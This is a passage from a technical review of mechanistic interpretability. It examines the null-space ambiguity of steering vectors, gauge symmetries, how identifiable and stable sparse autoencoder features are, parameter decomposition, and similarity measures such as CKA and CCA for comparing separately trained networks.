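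Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude the opposite, because they compare this movement with the change from replacing v by a random vector of the same length. The ratio was between 0.47 and 0.73, which they take as a sign that perpendicular additions are unusually harmless. But replacing v removes its effect and adds the random vector's. If J treated all directions alike, these two effects would be roughly perpendicular and equally large, so the combined change would be √2 times either one and the ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen are close to this, ranging from 0.67 to 0.73. For Llama, v moves the scores more than a random vector does, but Pythagoras' theorem still predicts the combined change well. For formality, the predicted change is 135 and the measured change was 137.

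Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from a different matrix, the covariance of the hidden vectors for 200 prompts. They report null fractions of about 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, although their own formula and ranks give about 99% and 93%. If each prompt contributes one vector, the covariance has at most 199 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would count as null whatever the model computed. The null space of J also consists of writing directions that do not affect the output, whereas the null space of the covariance consists of reading directions whose value never varies in the data. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the two.

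The paper's effect sizes compare steered texts with each other, never with unsteered text, so they don't show how much steering changed the texts. The paper says that steering reliably shifts behaviour, and the change in the scores shows that it has some effect, but if its effect on a trait is small, any two vectors will look equivalent. This matters most for the pair with a cosine of −0.54. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the cosine could equally have been 0.54. If v and a vector pointing partly against it give texts the same sentiment, the null space may be large, or neither vector may have changed the sentiment much.

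The equivalence seems to have failed in one experiment, where d was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on prompts like those used to extract the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' higher variance on these traits, but higher variance would make d smaller, because the standard deviation is in its denominator.

Steering vectors are ambiguous to the extent that J has a null space shared across prompts. The experiments do not show how large that null space is, so they do little to confirm or refute the theoretical point.

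### Null spaces and gauge freedom

The null-space ambiguity exists in a single network with frozen weights, where the different vectors v and v + v₀ produce the same output when added to the same hidden vector. A gauge transformation changes the weights. It turns v into Dv and J into JD⁻¹, so the effect of steering stays the same, but Dv is just v in new coordinates. Gauge freedom therefore adds no ambiguity to the choice of v in a given network.

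Venkatesh and Kurapath distinguish the two in an appendix, where they show that an invertible matrix can change v and the next layer's weights together. Their derivation allows any invertible matrix, but normalisation rules out most of them in a transformer.

A gauge transformation D takes a vector v₀ in the null space of J to Dv₀, which is in the null space of JD⁻¹. The set of all vectors with the same effect as v is therefore well defined in any coordinates. Picking one vector from this set requires a further rule, such as taking the shortest, and this requires a metric. Ordinary length works in an RMSNorm transformer. Whitened length is another option, and for a single linear output it selects a multiple of the pattern.

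### Directions defined by the Jacobian

The Jacobian can also be used to define directions for concepts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) averages the derivative of the final hidden vector with respect to the hidden vector h at layer ℓ, over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later tokens, to get a matrix J_ℓ. Multiplying J_ℓ by the unembedding U gives one row per token. The row for "soccer" measures how strongly a change in h at that layer tends to make the model say "soccer", now or later.

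Gurnee and colleagues call these rows lens vectors and use them both to read hidden vectors and to change them by addition. If length is measured with the ordinary dot product, moving a hidden vector along a lens vector raises that token's average score faster than moving it in any other direction. This direction is well defined in an RMSNorm transformer, but it may not resemble the way the concept normally appears in h.

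In their main experiment, they computed a concept vector by taking the hidden vector for the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the mean, which makes it a writing direction like a difference of means. They then approximated it by a combination of 16 lens vectors with nonnegative weights. The combination accounted for only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance, a cosine of about 0.25. That is close to the cosines between probe weights and patterns, so some of the gap may come from comparing reading directions with a writing direction.

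Next they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and swapped in another item, rescaling all the changes to the same size. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials with pure lens vectors, 59% with the lens part of the concept vector, and 5% with the remainder. This is better evidence of something like a null space than the perpendicular vectors were, because the swaps were equally large and each had a specific expected answer. But the test covers only one behaviour, naming the concept, and the remainder could matter for others. The lens vectors also did better partly because their definition already selects for effects on the output.

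### Rescaling by depth

The size of J_ℓ also depends on the choice of gauge. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, multiplies the residual stream at each layer ℓ by a positive number a_ℓ, which can differ between layers. Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so its input doesn't change. With suitable changes to what each layer writes, the model's output stays the same too, but J_ℓ is multiplied by a_L/a_ℓ, where L is the last layer. In a test on Qwen3.5-9B, doubling the stream from layer 20 onwards doubled the average diagonal entry of the Jacobian at layer 19 and left it unchanged at layer 20, while no output score changed by more than 0.000014.

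In a standard transformer, the relative size of J_ℓ at two layers is a definite property of the trained network. The skip connections pass h along with a factor of exactly 1, so the only rescaling allowed is a common one for all layers, which leaves J_ℓ unchanged. Mazaheri concludes that the magnitude of J_ℓ supports no claim about the model, and relies only on measures taken after the final normalisation, which removes the rescaling. This conclusion is a little too strong because, as Mazaheri says, the construction behind it needs an extra multiplier on the skip connections, so it re-describes the model in a different architecture.

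The size of J_ℓ is a poor guide to how much a layer matters, because later layers respond to proportional changes in the stream. A simple remedy is to multiply J_ℓ by |h_ℓ|/|h_L|, the ratio of typical stream lengths at layers ℓ and L, which cancels the factors a_ℓ and a_L.

### What survives of "the direction for a concept"

An invertible change of coordinates doesn't affect a probe's accuracy if the probe can change to match. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In Mazaheri's experiments on Qwen3.6-27B, a linear probe identified a passage's language from 20 possibilities 58% of the time, even when the model was asked only whether the passage contained a question mark. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 9%.

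The strength of a concept in a readout is also a poor measure of how much the model uses it. Mazaheri copied three components of the model's computation from one passage to another. All three changed the lens readout by amounts within 12% of each other, but their effects on the model's answer differed by a factor of seven.

Claims about writing to a hidden vector hold up if they name the vector added or removed, the layer and the behaviour, and compare the result with no intervention and with other vectors of the same size. Mazaheri's removal experiment meets most of this standard. Copying the whole hidden vector from another passage often made the model answer as if the text were in that passage's language. Removing the component along the language's lens vector reduced the rate of such answers by 19% to 46%, while removing an equally large random component had almost no effect. So the direction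 matters for this behaviour, but at least half of the effect does not depend on it.

The hardest part of the phrase "the direction for a concept" to defend is its implication that there is only one. Three candidates are generally different vectors: the best direction for reading the concept from the hidden vector h, the average difference the concept makes to h, and the shortest change to h that produces the concept in the output. The second depends on a dataset and the third on a metric. The three coincide only in special cases, such as when the hidden vectors vary equally and independently in every direction and the model's output responds to the concept exactly as the probe does.

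## Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors start from a concept the researcher has already named, such as formality. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses no labels to find directions that explain a large collection of hidden vectors, and researchers then try to work out what each direction represents.

### Superposition

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model probably represents far more than d properties of a text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) describes the "superposition hypothesis", that networks represent more features (meaningful properties with their own directions) than they have dimensions by using almost perpendicular directions.

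Three features can share a plane, for example, if their directions are 120 degrees apart: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first is active, with strength 1, then h = f₁. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns these into the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, then h = f₁ + f₂, and the same procedure gives them strengths of 0.5, half their true values. The arrangement therefore works best for features that are rarely active together. It also needs the ReLU to remove the values of −0.5, which would otherwise be errors. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) likewise attributes superposition in small autoencoders to the nonlinear function.

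### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let the columns of a matrix F be the feature directions and let the list a contain their strengths, so that h = Fa. In the example, F has two rows and three columns. An SAE learns such a matrix, called its dictionary, along with an encoder that estimates the strengths:

a = ReLU(Eh + b), ĥ = Fa + c.

Here b and c are biases, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Each entry of a is called a latent. Training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ‖a‖₁, where the L1 norm ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of a. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each input.

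Each latent has a reading direction, its row of E, and a writing direction, its column of F. Templeton and colleagues used both in SAEs with up to 34 million latents, trained on the residual stream of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. When the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

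### Sparsity as a gauge fixing

Good reconstruction does not determine the features. For any invertible matrix B,

h = Fa = (FB)(B⁻¹a),

so the dictionary FB with strengths B⁻¹a reconstructs every hidden vector equally well. Earlier gauge transformations changed a network's weights. Here the network and its hidden vectors stay fixed, and the freedom lies in how we split the hidden vectors into parts.

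*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves the special case in which F has perpendicular columns of length 1 and B is a rotation. Such a rotation may worsen the performance of a probe that uses only one latent, but not of one that uses them all. For instance, rotating by 45 degrees turns the strengths (1, 0) into (0.71, −0.71), so a feature that had its own latent is now split between two.

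The L1 penalty removes most of this freedom. Suppose two inputs have strengths (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their L1 norms add up to 2. A 45-degree rotation changes the strengths to (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), which raises the total to 2.83. A squared penalty would be the same before and after the rotation, because the sum of squares stays at 2.

Suppose C = B⁻¹ preserves the L1 norm of every a. Each column of C is the image of a list with a single 1, so it has norm 1. Activating two latents together, with the same sign or opposite signs, gives ‖c_i + c_j‖₁ = ‖c_i − c_j‖₁ = 2. For any numbers x and y, |x + y| + |x − y| is twice the larger of |x| and |y|. Summing this over the rows shows that the larger absolute values sum to 2. All the absolute values in the two columns also sum to 2, so the smaller one in each row must be zero. No two columns of C therefore have nonzero entries in the same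 row. Since C is square and invertible, each column has exactly one nonzero entry, which is 1 or −1.

The L1 norm leaves only the freedom to reorder features and flip their signs. These operations also form the symmetry group of a tanh layer. If the feature strengths cannot be negative, only reordering remains.

Halving the strengths and doubling F would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Many SAEs prevent this by keeping every column of F at length 1. Templeton and colleagues instead multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its column.

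When there are more latents than dimensions, different strengths can give the same h even with F fixed. In the example, f₁ + f₂ + f₃ = 0, so the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (1 + t, t, t) both give f₁. For t ≥ 0, the second list has an L1 norm of 1 + 3t, so the penalty is smallest at t = 0.

### Independence instead of sparsity

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses axes to make the components statistically independent. Suppose the hidden vectors are linear mixtures of independent sources, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Whitening the hidden vectors recovers the sources up to a rotation. If the sources are Gaussian, their joint density depends only on the length of the vector, so every rotation gives the same distribution and no amount of data can reveal the original axes.

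Other sources leave a trace in the kurtosis. If two independent sources both have excess kurtosis κ, the mixture s₁cos θ + s₂sin θ has excess kurtosis

κ(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ).

The excess kurtosis is κ along the original axes and κ/2 halfway between them. For example, a source that is zero 90% of the time and otherwise ±√10 has an excess kurtosis of 7, and an equal mixture of two such sources has 3.5. For Gaussian sources, κ is zero and the angle makes no difference. ICA can recover the sources as long as at most one of them is Gaussian.

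Features that are usually zero are far from Gaussian, so ICA and sparsity often lead to the same axes. But standard ICA finds at most d directions, so it cannot separate features in superposition.

### When a sparse dictionary can be recovered

A penalty that rules out most changes of coordinates can still have several equally good minima. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem that excludes this under strict conditions. If at most k features are active at a time, the theorem requires that no two different lists of strengths, each with at most k nonzero entries, give the same h (the "spark condition"). The three directions in the plane satisfy this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because f₁ + f₂ = −f₃.

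By the theorem, for m latents there is a set of k·C(m, k)² lists of strengths that determines the dictionary, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents. Any two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and exactly reconstruct the hidden vectors corresponding to these lists are the same up to order and scale.

For 16 latents with 3 active, the formula gives 940,800 examples. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, it gives more than 10³⁶⁰. That many may not be necessary. In a test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions and 50,000 examples, TopK SAEs reached a mean cosine of 0.97 with the true directions, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. The theorem does not apply to SAEs for language models, because none of them reconstructs its inputs exactly.

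Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove an approximate version. Two SAEs nearly agree, up to order and sign, if four conditions hold:

- Both reconstruct almost every input accurately.
- For almost any two inputs, the latents active on either one have nearly perpendicular directions.
- Features occur in varied combinations, and no two always occur together.
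- The strengths of active features vary enough.

The second condition still allows a dictionary to contain similar directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) makes the related point that closely aligned features are not a problem if they are never active on the same input.

Even two SAEs with the same dictionary can activate different latents for the same input. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (2, 1) is 2 times the first direction plus 1 times the second. It is also 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both descriptions use two latents, so a TopK rule with k = 2 allows both. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries always allow this kind of ambiguity.

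For standard TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with 40 of 4,096 latents active, the mean cosine between matched directions was 0.81. The overlap between the sets of active latents (the number shared divided by the number in at least one set) was only 0.40, which corresponds to about 23 of the 40 latents being shared. Allowing negative strengths raised the mean cosine to 0.87 and the overlap to 0.63.

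A version that also penalised overlapping directions and computed the strengths in five steps recovered synthetic features almost perfectly. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error but was slightly less stable than the standard SAE. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimisation. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Beyond SAEs*, where they solved for the strengths separately for each input instead of using a linear encoder. This made dictionaries 17.6% more consistent than the average of six SAE baselines across four vision and language settings.

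### Correlated and dense features

An SAE can find the sparsest description and still recover the wrong features. Suppose (1, 0) represents "begins with L" and (0, 1) represents "lion". The token "lion" has both properties, so its hidden vector is (1, 1) and the L1 norm of its true feature strengths is 2. A single latent along (0.71, 0.71) can represent the same vector with a strength of 1.41. An SAE trained for sparsity will therefore tend to learn the mixed direction and leave its "begins with L" latent inactive on "lion", which researchers call feature absorption.

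Less extreme correlation can also cause mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes SAEs trained on artificial data in which one feature was correlated with four others. The latents for those four also contained a component of the first feature, which was positive when the correlations were positive and negative when they were negative. There was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated.

A sparsity penalty can favour the wrong axes when features are always active. Suppose two independent features each have strength 1 or −1 on every input. The L1 norm is always 2 along the true axes. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, one strength is 0 and the other is ±1.41 on each input, so the L1 norm falls to 1.41. ICA would find the true axes, because the excess kurtosis is further from zero along them (−2) than along the rotated axes (−1).

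### The metric in the reconstruction error

Sparsity fixes the axes only after we choose how to measure reconstruction error, and |h − ĥ|² uses the ordinary dot product. Suppose h = (3, 1) and an SAE has one latent per axis but can activate only one latent. Keeping the first coordinate is better, because it leaves an error of 1 rather than 9. If we multiply the second coordinate by 10 and adjust the network so that it still computes the same function, h becomes (3, 10). The errors are then 100 and 9, so the SAE does better by keeping the second coordinate.

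An exact reconstruction would stay exact in any coordinates, but real SAEs reconstruct imperfectly, and the metric determines what they leave out. The metric also affects the sparsity penalty through the lengths of the dictionary's columns.

In the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm, the relative size of two errors is well defined, but it may be a poor measure of how much they affect the model's predictions. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Geometric Wall* that SAE training ignores this effect, which the Fisher metric would measure. They cite earlier work in which replacing a hidden vector with its SAE reconstruction raised the model's loss several times as much as a random change of the same size. Their own experiments do not use the Fisher metric.

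*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trains SAEs to minimise the KL divergence between the model's original output distribution and its output distribution when the reconstruction replaces h.

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) keeps the Euclidean error but adds a term for how well linear probes work on the reconstruction. In GPT-2, this reduced the difference between probe predictions on the original and reconstructed vectors by 10.6–11.4%, with no increase in Euclidean error. So SAEs with almost the same error can preserve different information. However, the new SAEs did worse on a task that used the frozen model, and in Pythia, probes that use only a few latents did not improve. The new term could not replace the Euclidean error. Because its probes are refit to the reconstruction, rotating every reconstructed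 vector would not change the term, but would give the frozen network the wrong vectors.

Whitening, which Cain recommends for comparing representations, also changes the metric. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on whitened hidden vectors from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For TopK SAEs, the accuracy of a probe that reads a single latent rose from 0.754 to 0.809, while the variance explained fell from 0.837 to 0.794. ReLU SAEs showed similar changes and also improved on two tests in which the researchers removed chosen latents, from 0.176 to 0.271 and from 0.021 to 0.098. TopK SAEs did not change significantly on those tests.

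The experiment does not isolate the effect of the metric. The SAE imposes sparsity in the whitened space, but training converts the reconstruction back to the original space before measuring its error. Whitening therefore changes the scale of the latents and the course of training, while the error stays Euclidean. The results still show that the choice of coordinates affects what an SAE learns, and that better reconstruction does not guarantee more useful latents.

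### Whether different runs find the same features

If SAEs recovered a model's true features, retraining one from different random weights should give the same dictionary in a different order. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximise the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

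By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared latents had clear interpretations, so a single run misses features that another would find.

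Song and colleagues are more optimistic, reporting a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M. This figure is the mean cosine between matched latents, not the share of features recovered. It would be 0.80 if every pair were 37 degrees apart, or if 80% of the pairs were identical and the rest were perpendicular. Their data are closer to the second case, with about 83% of pairs having a cosine above 0.58. Mean cosines ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. Song and colleagues also selected the training settings that gave the highest consistency, which biases the figure upward.

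Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide more evidence from GPT-2, including results from 96 TopK SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own, and unstable if at most 5% do.

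| Type of SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each latent. The SAEs in the first two rows explain almost the same amount of variance. The ReLU SAE is clearly more stable, but it uses nearly three times as many active latents. This supports Paulo and Belrose, who also compared types of SAE on GPT-2. The ranking may differ for Pythia with tuned settings.

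More training makes latents more stable, but only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched latents rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million, even though reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. They also prove that the dictionaries converge as the data grow, but the proof assumes that all the best dictionaries have the same features and that training finds one of them. The experiments with different seeds cast doubt on this assumption.

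### What the unstable features are

Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable latents more often responded to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments.

Many of the SAE latents that change between training runs may belong to different bases for the same subspace. An experiment on artificial data shows how this could happen. The data had 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. SAEs consistently recovered the other 80. A typical latent for the features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, even though the SAEs found similar subspaces each time.

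In GPT-2, the main directions of the unstable latents from one run also accounted for most of the variation among those from another. The subspaces these directions span are large, which weakens this evidence. Their effective dimension was about 60% of the full 768, and a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

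In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, few of the latents were stable across runs, but many still scored highly on an automated test of interpretability. So a plausible explanation of a latent is not enough to show that the latent reflects something the model has learned, and stability across runs is a useful additional check.

### Features, neurons and stream coordinates

Templeton and colleagues checked whether their SAE latents merely duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3. The latents also did not correlate strongly with any coordinate of the residual stream, which fits the evidence that the stream's privileged axes mostly reflect the training process. In an automated comparison of 100 latents with 100 neurons, the latents were significantly more interpretable on average.

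The low correlations rule out a one-to-one match between most latents and neurons, but the neurons may still help to represent those latents. For example, a neuron that sums ten independent features of equal variance has a correlation of only 1/√10, about 0.32, with each feature.

### Whether activations are enough

An SAE trained only on hidden vectors finds features of the activations, but it cannot show which of them the model uses. For example, two networks can have the same first layer but different readouts, (1, 1) and (1, 0). Their hidden vectors are identical, so an SAE would learn the same dictionary for both, even though the second network ignores the second coordinate. Finding the same features across seeds does not show that the model uses them, because they may come from structure in the data. Training SAEs on the model's outputs partly addresses this problem because their error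 then depends on the later layers.

*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) starts from redundancy in the weights. It defines an effective number of parameters, n, by measuring how much of the nearby weight space gives almost the same outputs. The volume of nearby weight space where the average squared change in output stays below ε shrinks in proportion to ε^(n/2). The linear toy network has six weights, but its effective number of parameters is 2.

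Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of such redundancy: linearly dependent activations, linearly dependent gradients, and ReLUs that switch on for the same inputs. Their "interaction basis" is a coordinate system unaffected by the first two. They expect features to interact more sparsely in such coordinates.

A simplified version shows how a basis can be independent of an arbitrary metric. Let Σ be the average of hhᵀ, as in whitening, and let M be the average of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the output. A change of coordinates D turns M into D⁻ᵀMD⁻¹, so ΣM becomes D(ΣM)D⁻¹. Its eigenvalues stay the same, and its eigenvectors transform as writing directions do, from v to Dv. In the toy network with readout (2, 3) and Σ equal to the identity, the main eigenvector is (2, 3), with eigenvalue 13. Applying D = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] changes the eigenvector to D(2, 3) = (5, 3) and leaves the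 eigenvalue at 13.

A follow-up from the same year, *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a practical version that uses the derivatives between neighbouring layers. This version gave sparser interactions than principal components did in a network for modular addition and in an image classifier, but no substantial improvement in language models. Superposition may be part of the reason, because a basis has at most d directions.

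### Decomposing the parameters

Another approach decomposes the weights instead of the hidden vectors. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues write a network's parameters as a sum of components, each meant to carry out one part of the computation. Each component should be simple (for example, a low-rank matrix), and the network should need only a few of them for any one input.

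The first requirement alone again does not determine the components, since P₁ + P₂ = (P₁ + R) + (P₂ − R) for any R. As in an SAE, sparsity is needed to select one decomposition. But here sparsity means that removing most components barely changes the output, which does not require a metric on the hidden vectors. A linear change of hidden coordinates also transforms every component in the same way and preserves its rank. The experiments in the 2025 paper used toy models with known mechanisms, so it remained untested whether the method finds the right components in a language model.

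### Why the allowed maps must be limited

Accepting only results that hold in every coordinate system, including curved ones chosen separately for each layer, would avoid having to choose coordinates, but it would leave very little to study. Near any point, a layer acts like a matrix J, and new coordinates before and after the layer turn it into D₂JD₁⁻¹. Suitable choices of D₁ and D₂ can produce any matrix of the same shape and rank, so the rank is the only local structure that survives. These choices can always make the matrix diagonal, so finding that a layer's features interact sparsely would be uninformative. Some global properties would also survive, such as whether the hidden vectors that lead to a given output form a line or a loop.

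Unrestricted maps cause a similar problem when researchers test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. A standard test maps the hidden vector to the algorithm's intermediate variables, replaces one variable with its value for a different input, and maps the result back. If the network's output then changes as the algorithm's would, the network passes.

A flexible enough map is almost guaranteed to succeed, because it can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. As long as different inputs have different hidden vectors, the map can assign to each vector whatever values the algorithm requires. The inverse map can then send each altered set of values to a hidden vector that produces the predicted output, if such a vector exists.

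In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved under fairly general assumptions that unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm. They also trained nonlinear maps on language models with random weights, which could not choose which of two names completes a sentence. The maps still passed the matching test for that task with 100% accuracy. A successful match is therefore evidence about the network only if the allowed maps are too simple to carry out the algorithm on their own.

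## Two networks trained separately

Two networks trained on the same task from different random weights almost never end up on the same orbit, so no gauge transformation turns one exactly into the other. How close a transformation can bring them depends on which transformations one allows, because a map flexible enough to match any network to any algorithm can also match any two networks to each other.

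To compare two networks, we run the same n inputs through both. The hidden vectors of one network form the rows of a matrix X, and those of the other form the rows of Y. Each column lists the responses of one neuron, and we subtract the mean from every column. A change of coordinates D in the first network turns X into XDᵀ.

### Four measures and what they ignore

Neuron matching ignores the order of the neurons. It pairs them up so that the average correlation is as high as possible:

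max over orderings π of (1/d) Σ_j |ρ(X_π(j), Y_j)|,

where ρ is the correlation between two columns. Correlation ignores a neuron's scale, and the absolute value ignores its sign. The score is therefore unaffected by the usual symmetries of ReLU and tanh layers.

Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation or reflection Q that minimises ‖XQ − Y‖², the sum of squared differences. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(QᵀXᵀY). If XᵀY has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the trace is largest at Q = UVᵀ, where it equals the sum of the singular values. The smallest squared distance is thus

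‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY).

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores uniform scaling as well as rotations and reflections. Its linear version is the cosine between the similarity matrices XXᵀ and YYᵀ, treated as two long lists of numbers:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores all of GL(d), because it whitens both sets of vectors first. The canonical correlations are the singular values of

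(XᵀX)^(−1/2) XᵀY (YᵀY)^(−1/2),

and a common summary is their mean.

Suppose the first network has two neurons, whose responses to four inputs are a = (1, 1, −1, −1) and b = (1, −1, 1, −1). The table compares this network with four possible second networks.

| Neurons of the second network | Neuron matching | Squared Procrustes distance | CKA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b and a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
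| (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b and b | 0.85 | 2.11 | 0.80 | 1 |
| a and 10b | 1 | 324 | 0.71 | 1 |

The last row shows why the measure should match the layer's symmetries. In a ReLU layer, multiplying one neuron by 10 is a symmetry, yet it lowers CKA to 0.71. CKA and Procrustes analysis fit the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer better, since its symmetries are rotations, reflections and an overall scale. CCA fits the queries of an attention head without RoPE. Any of these measures can mislead when networks have spare neurons, because two such networks can compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated similarity matrices.

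### When a measure ignores too much

CCA is invariant to all invertible maps, so it never counts a change of coordinates as a real difference. But Kornblith and colleagues showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that any index with this invariance is useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs.

Suppose X and Y each contain n linearly independent hidden vectors of length d. We can extend each set to a basis of the whole space, so some invertible matrix maps X to Y. A similarity index that is unchanged by invertible linear maps must therefore give X and Y the same similarity to any third network, even if X comes from a trained network and Y is random noise.

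Adding inputs lowers the canonical correlations between unrelated networks only gradually. The sum of the squared canonical correlations measures the overlap between the d-dimensional spaces that the columns of X and Y span. With n inputs, projecting a vector onto a random d-dimensional subspace preserves on average a fraction d/n of its squared length, so two unrelated networks with d neurons each have a mean squared canonical correlation of about d/n. For 768 neurons, this is 0.77 with 1,000 inputs and still 0.08 with 10,000.

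One can instead fit a linear map on some inputs and test it on others. If there are fewer inputs used for fitting than dimensions, many maps fit perfectly, and choosing among them requires another rule. Ridge regression favors smaller maps, but measuring a map's size again requires a metric.

Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA as the alternative and found that it could identify corresponding layers in networks trained from different initial weights, a task on which measures based on CCA did poorly. CKA has the opposite weakness, because it gives directions with high variance much more influence. Suppose two networks share one feature of variance 100, and each also has nine features of variance 1 that are uncorrelated with everything in the other. The shared feature contributes 100² = 10,000 to the numerator, and each factor in the denominator is √(10,000 + 9), so CKA is 0.999, but the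 mean canonical correlation is 0.1. *Representation biases* (2025) notes more generally that two systems can have high representational alignment even if they align on only some of their features.

### Whether separately trained networks share axes

CKA and Procrustes analysis discard the axes, so they cannot show whether two networks have similar individual neurons. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by scoring how well the units of two systems match, rotating one system's representation, and scoring the match again. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not lower the score.

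Khosla and colleagues applied the test to recordings from several brain systems and to convolutional networks trained on natural images and sounds. The axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages than rotated ones.

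De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, repeated the test on the residual streams of 12 language models. They showed each model 627 sentences and averaged the hidden vectors over the tokens of each sentence, leaving out the first token because its vector was often far longer than the rest. For every coordinate of one model, they found the most correlated coordinate of another on some of the sentences, and then measured the correlation of these pairs on new sentences. Several coordinates could share a partner, which allowed for models of different widths. (CCA on the same data would have been pointless, since even the smallest model has more than 627 dimensions.)

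With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation was 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but positive in all 12 comparisons, with a confidence interval of 0.016 to 0.027. A second Pythia-160M trained from another seed matched the first somewhat better, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its correlation by about as much as it did for the other models. So more than nine tenths of the score does not depend on the axes, probably because random directions also pick up the strong signals that the models share.

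De Varda and colleagues found the same pattern when they matched coordinates to brain scans of people reading the sentences. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. It also lowered the match between coordinates and linguistic properties such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is.

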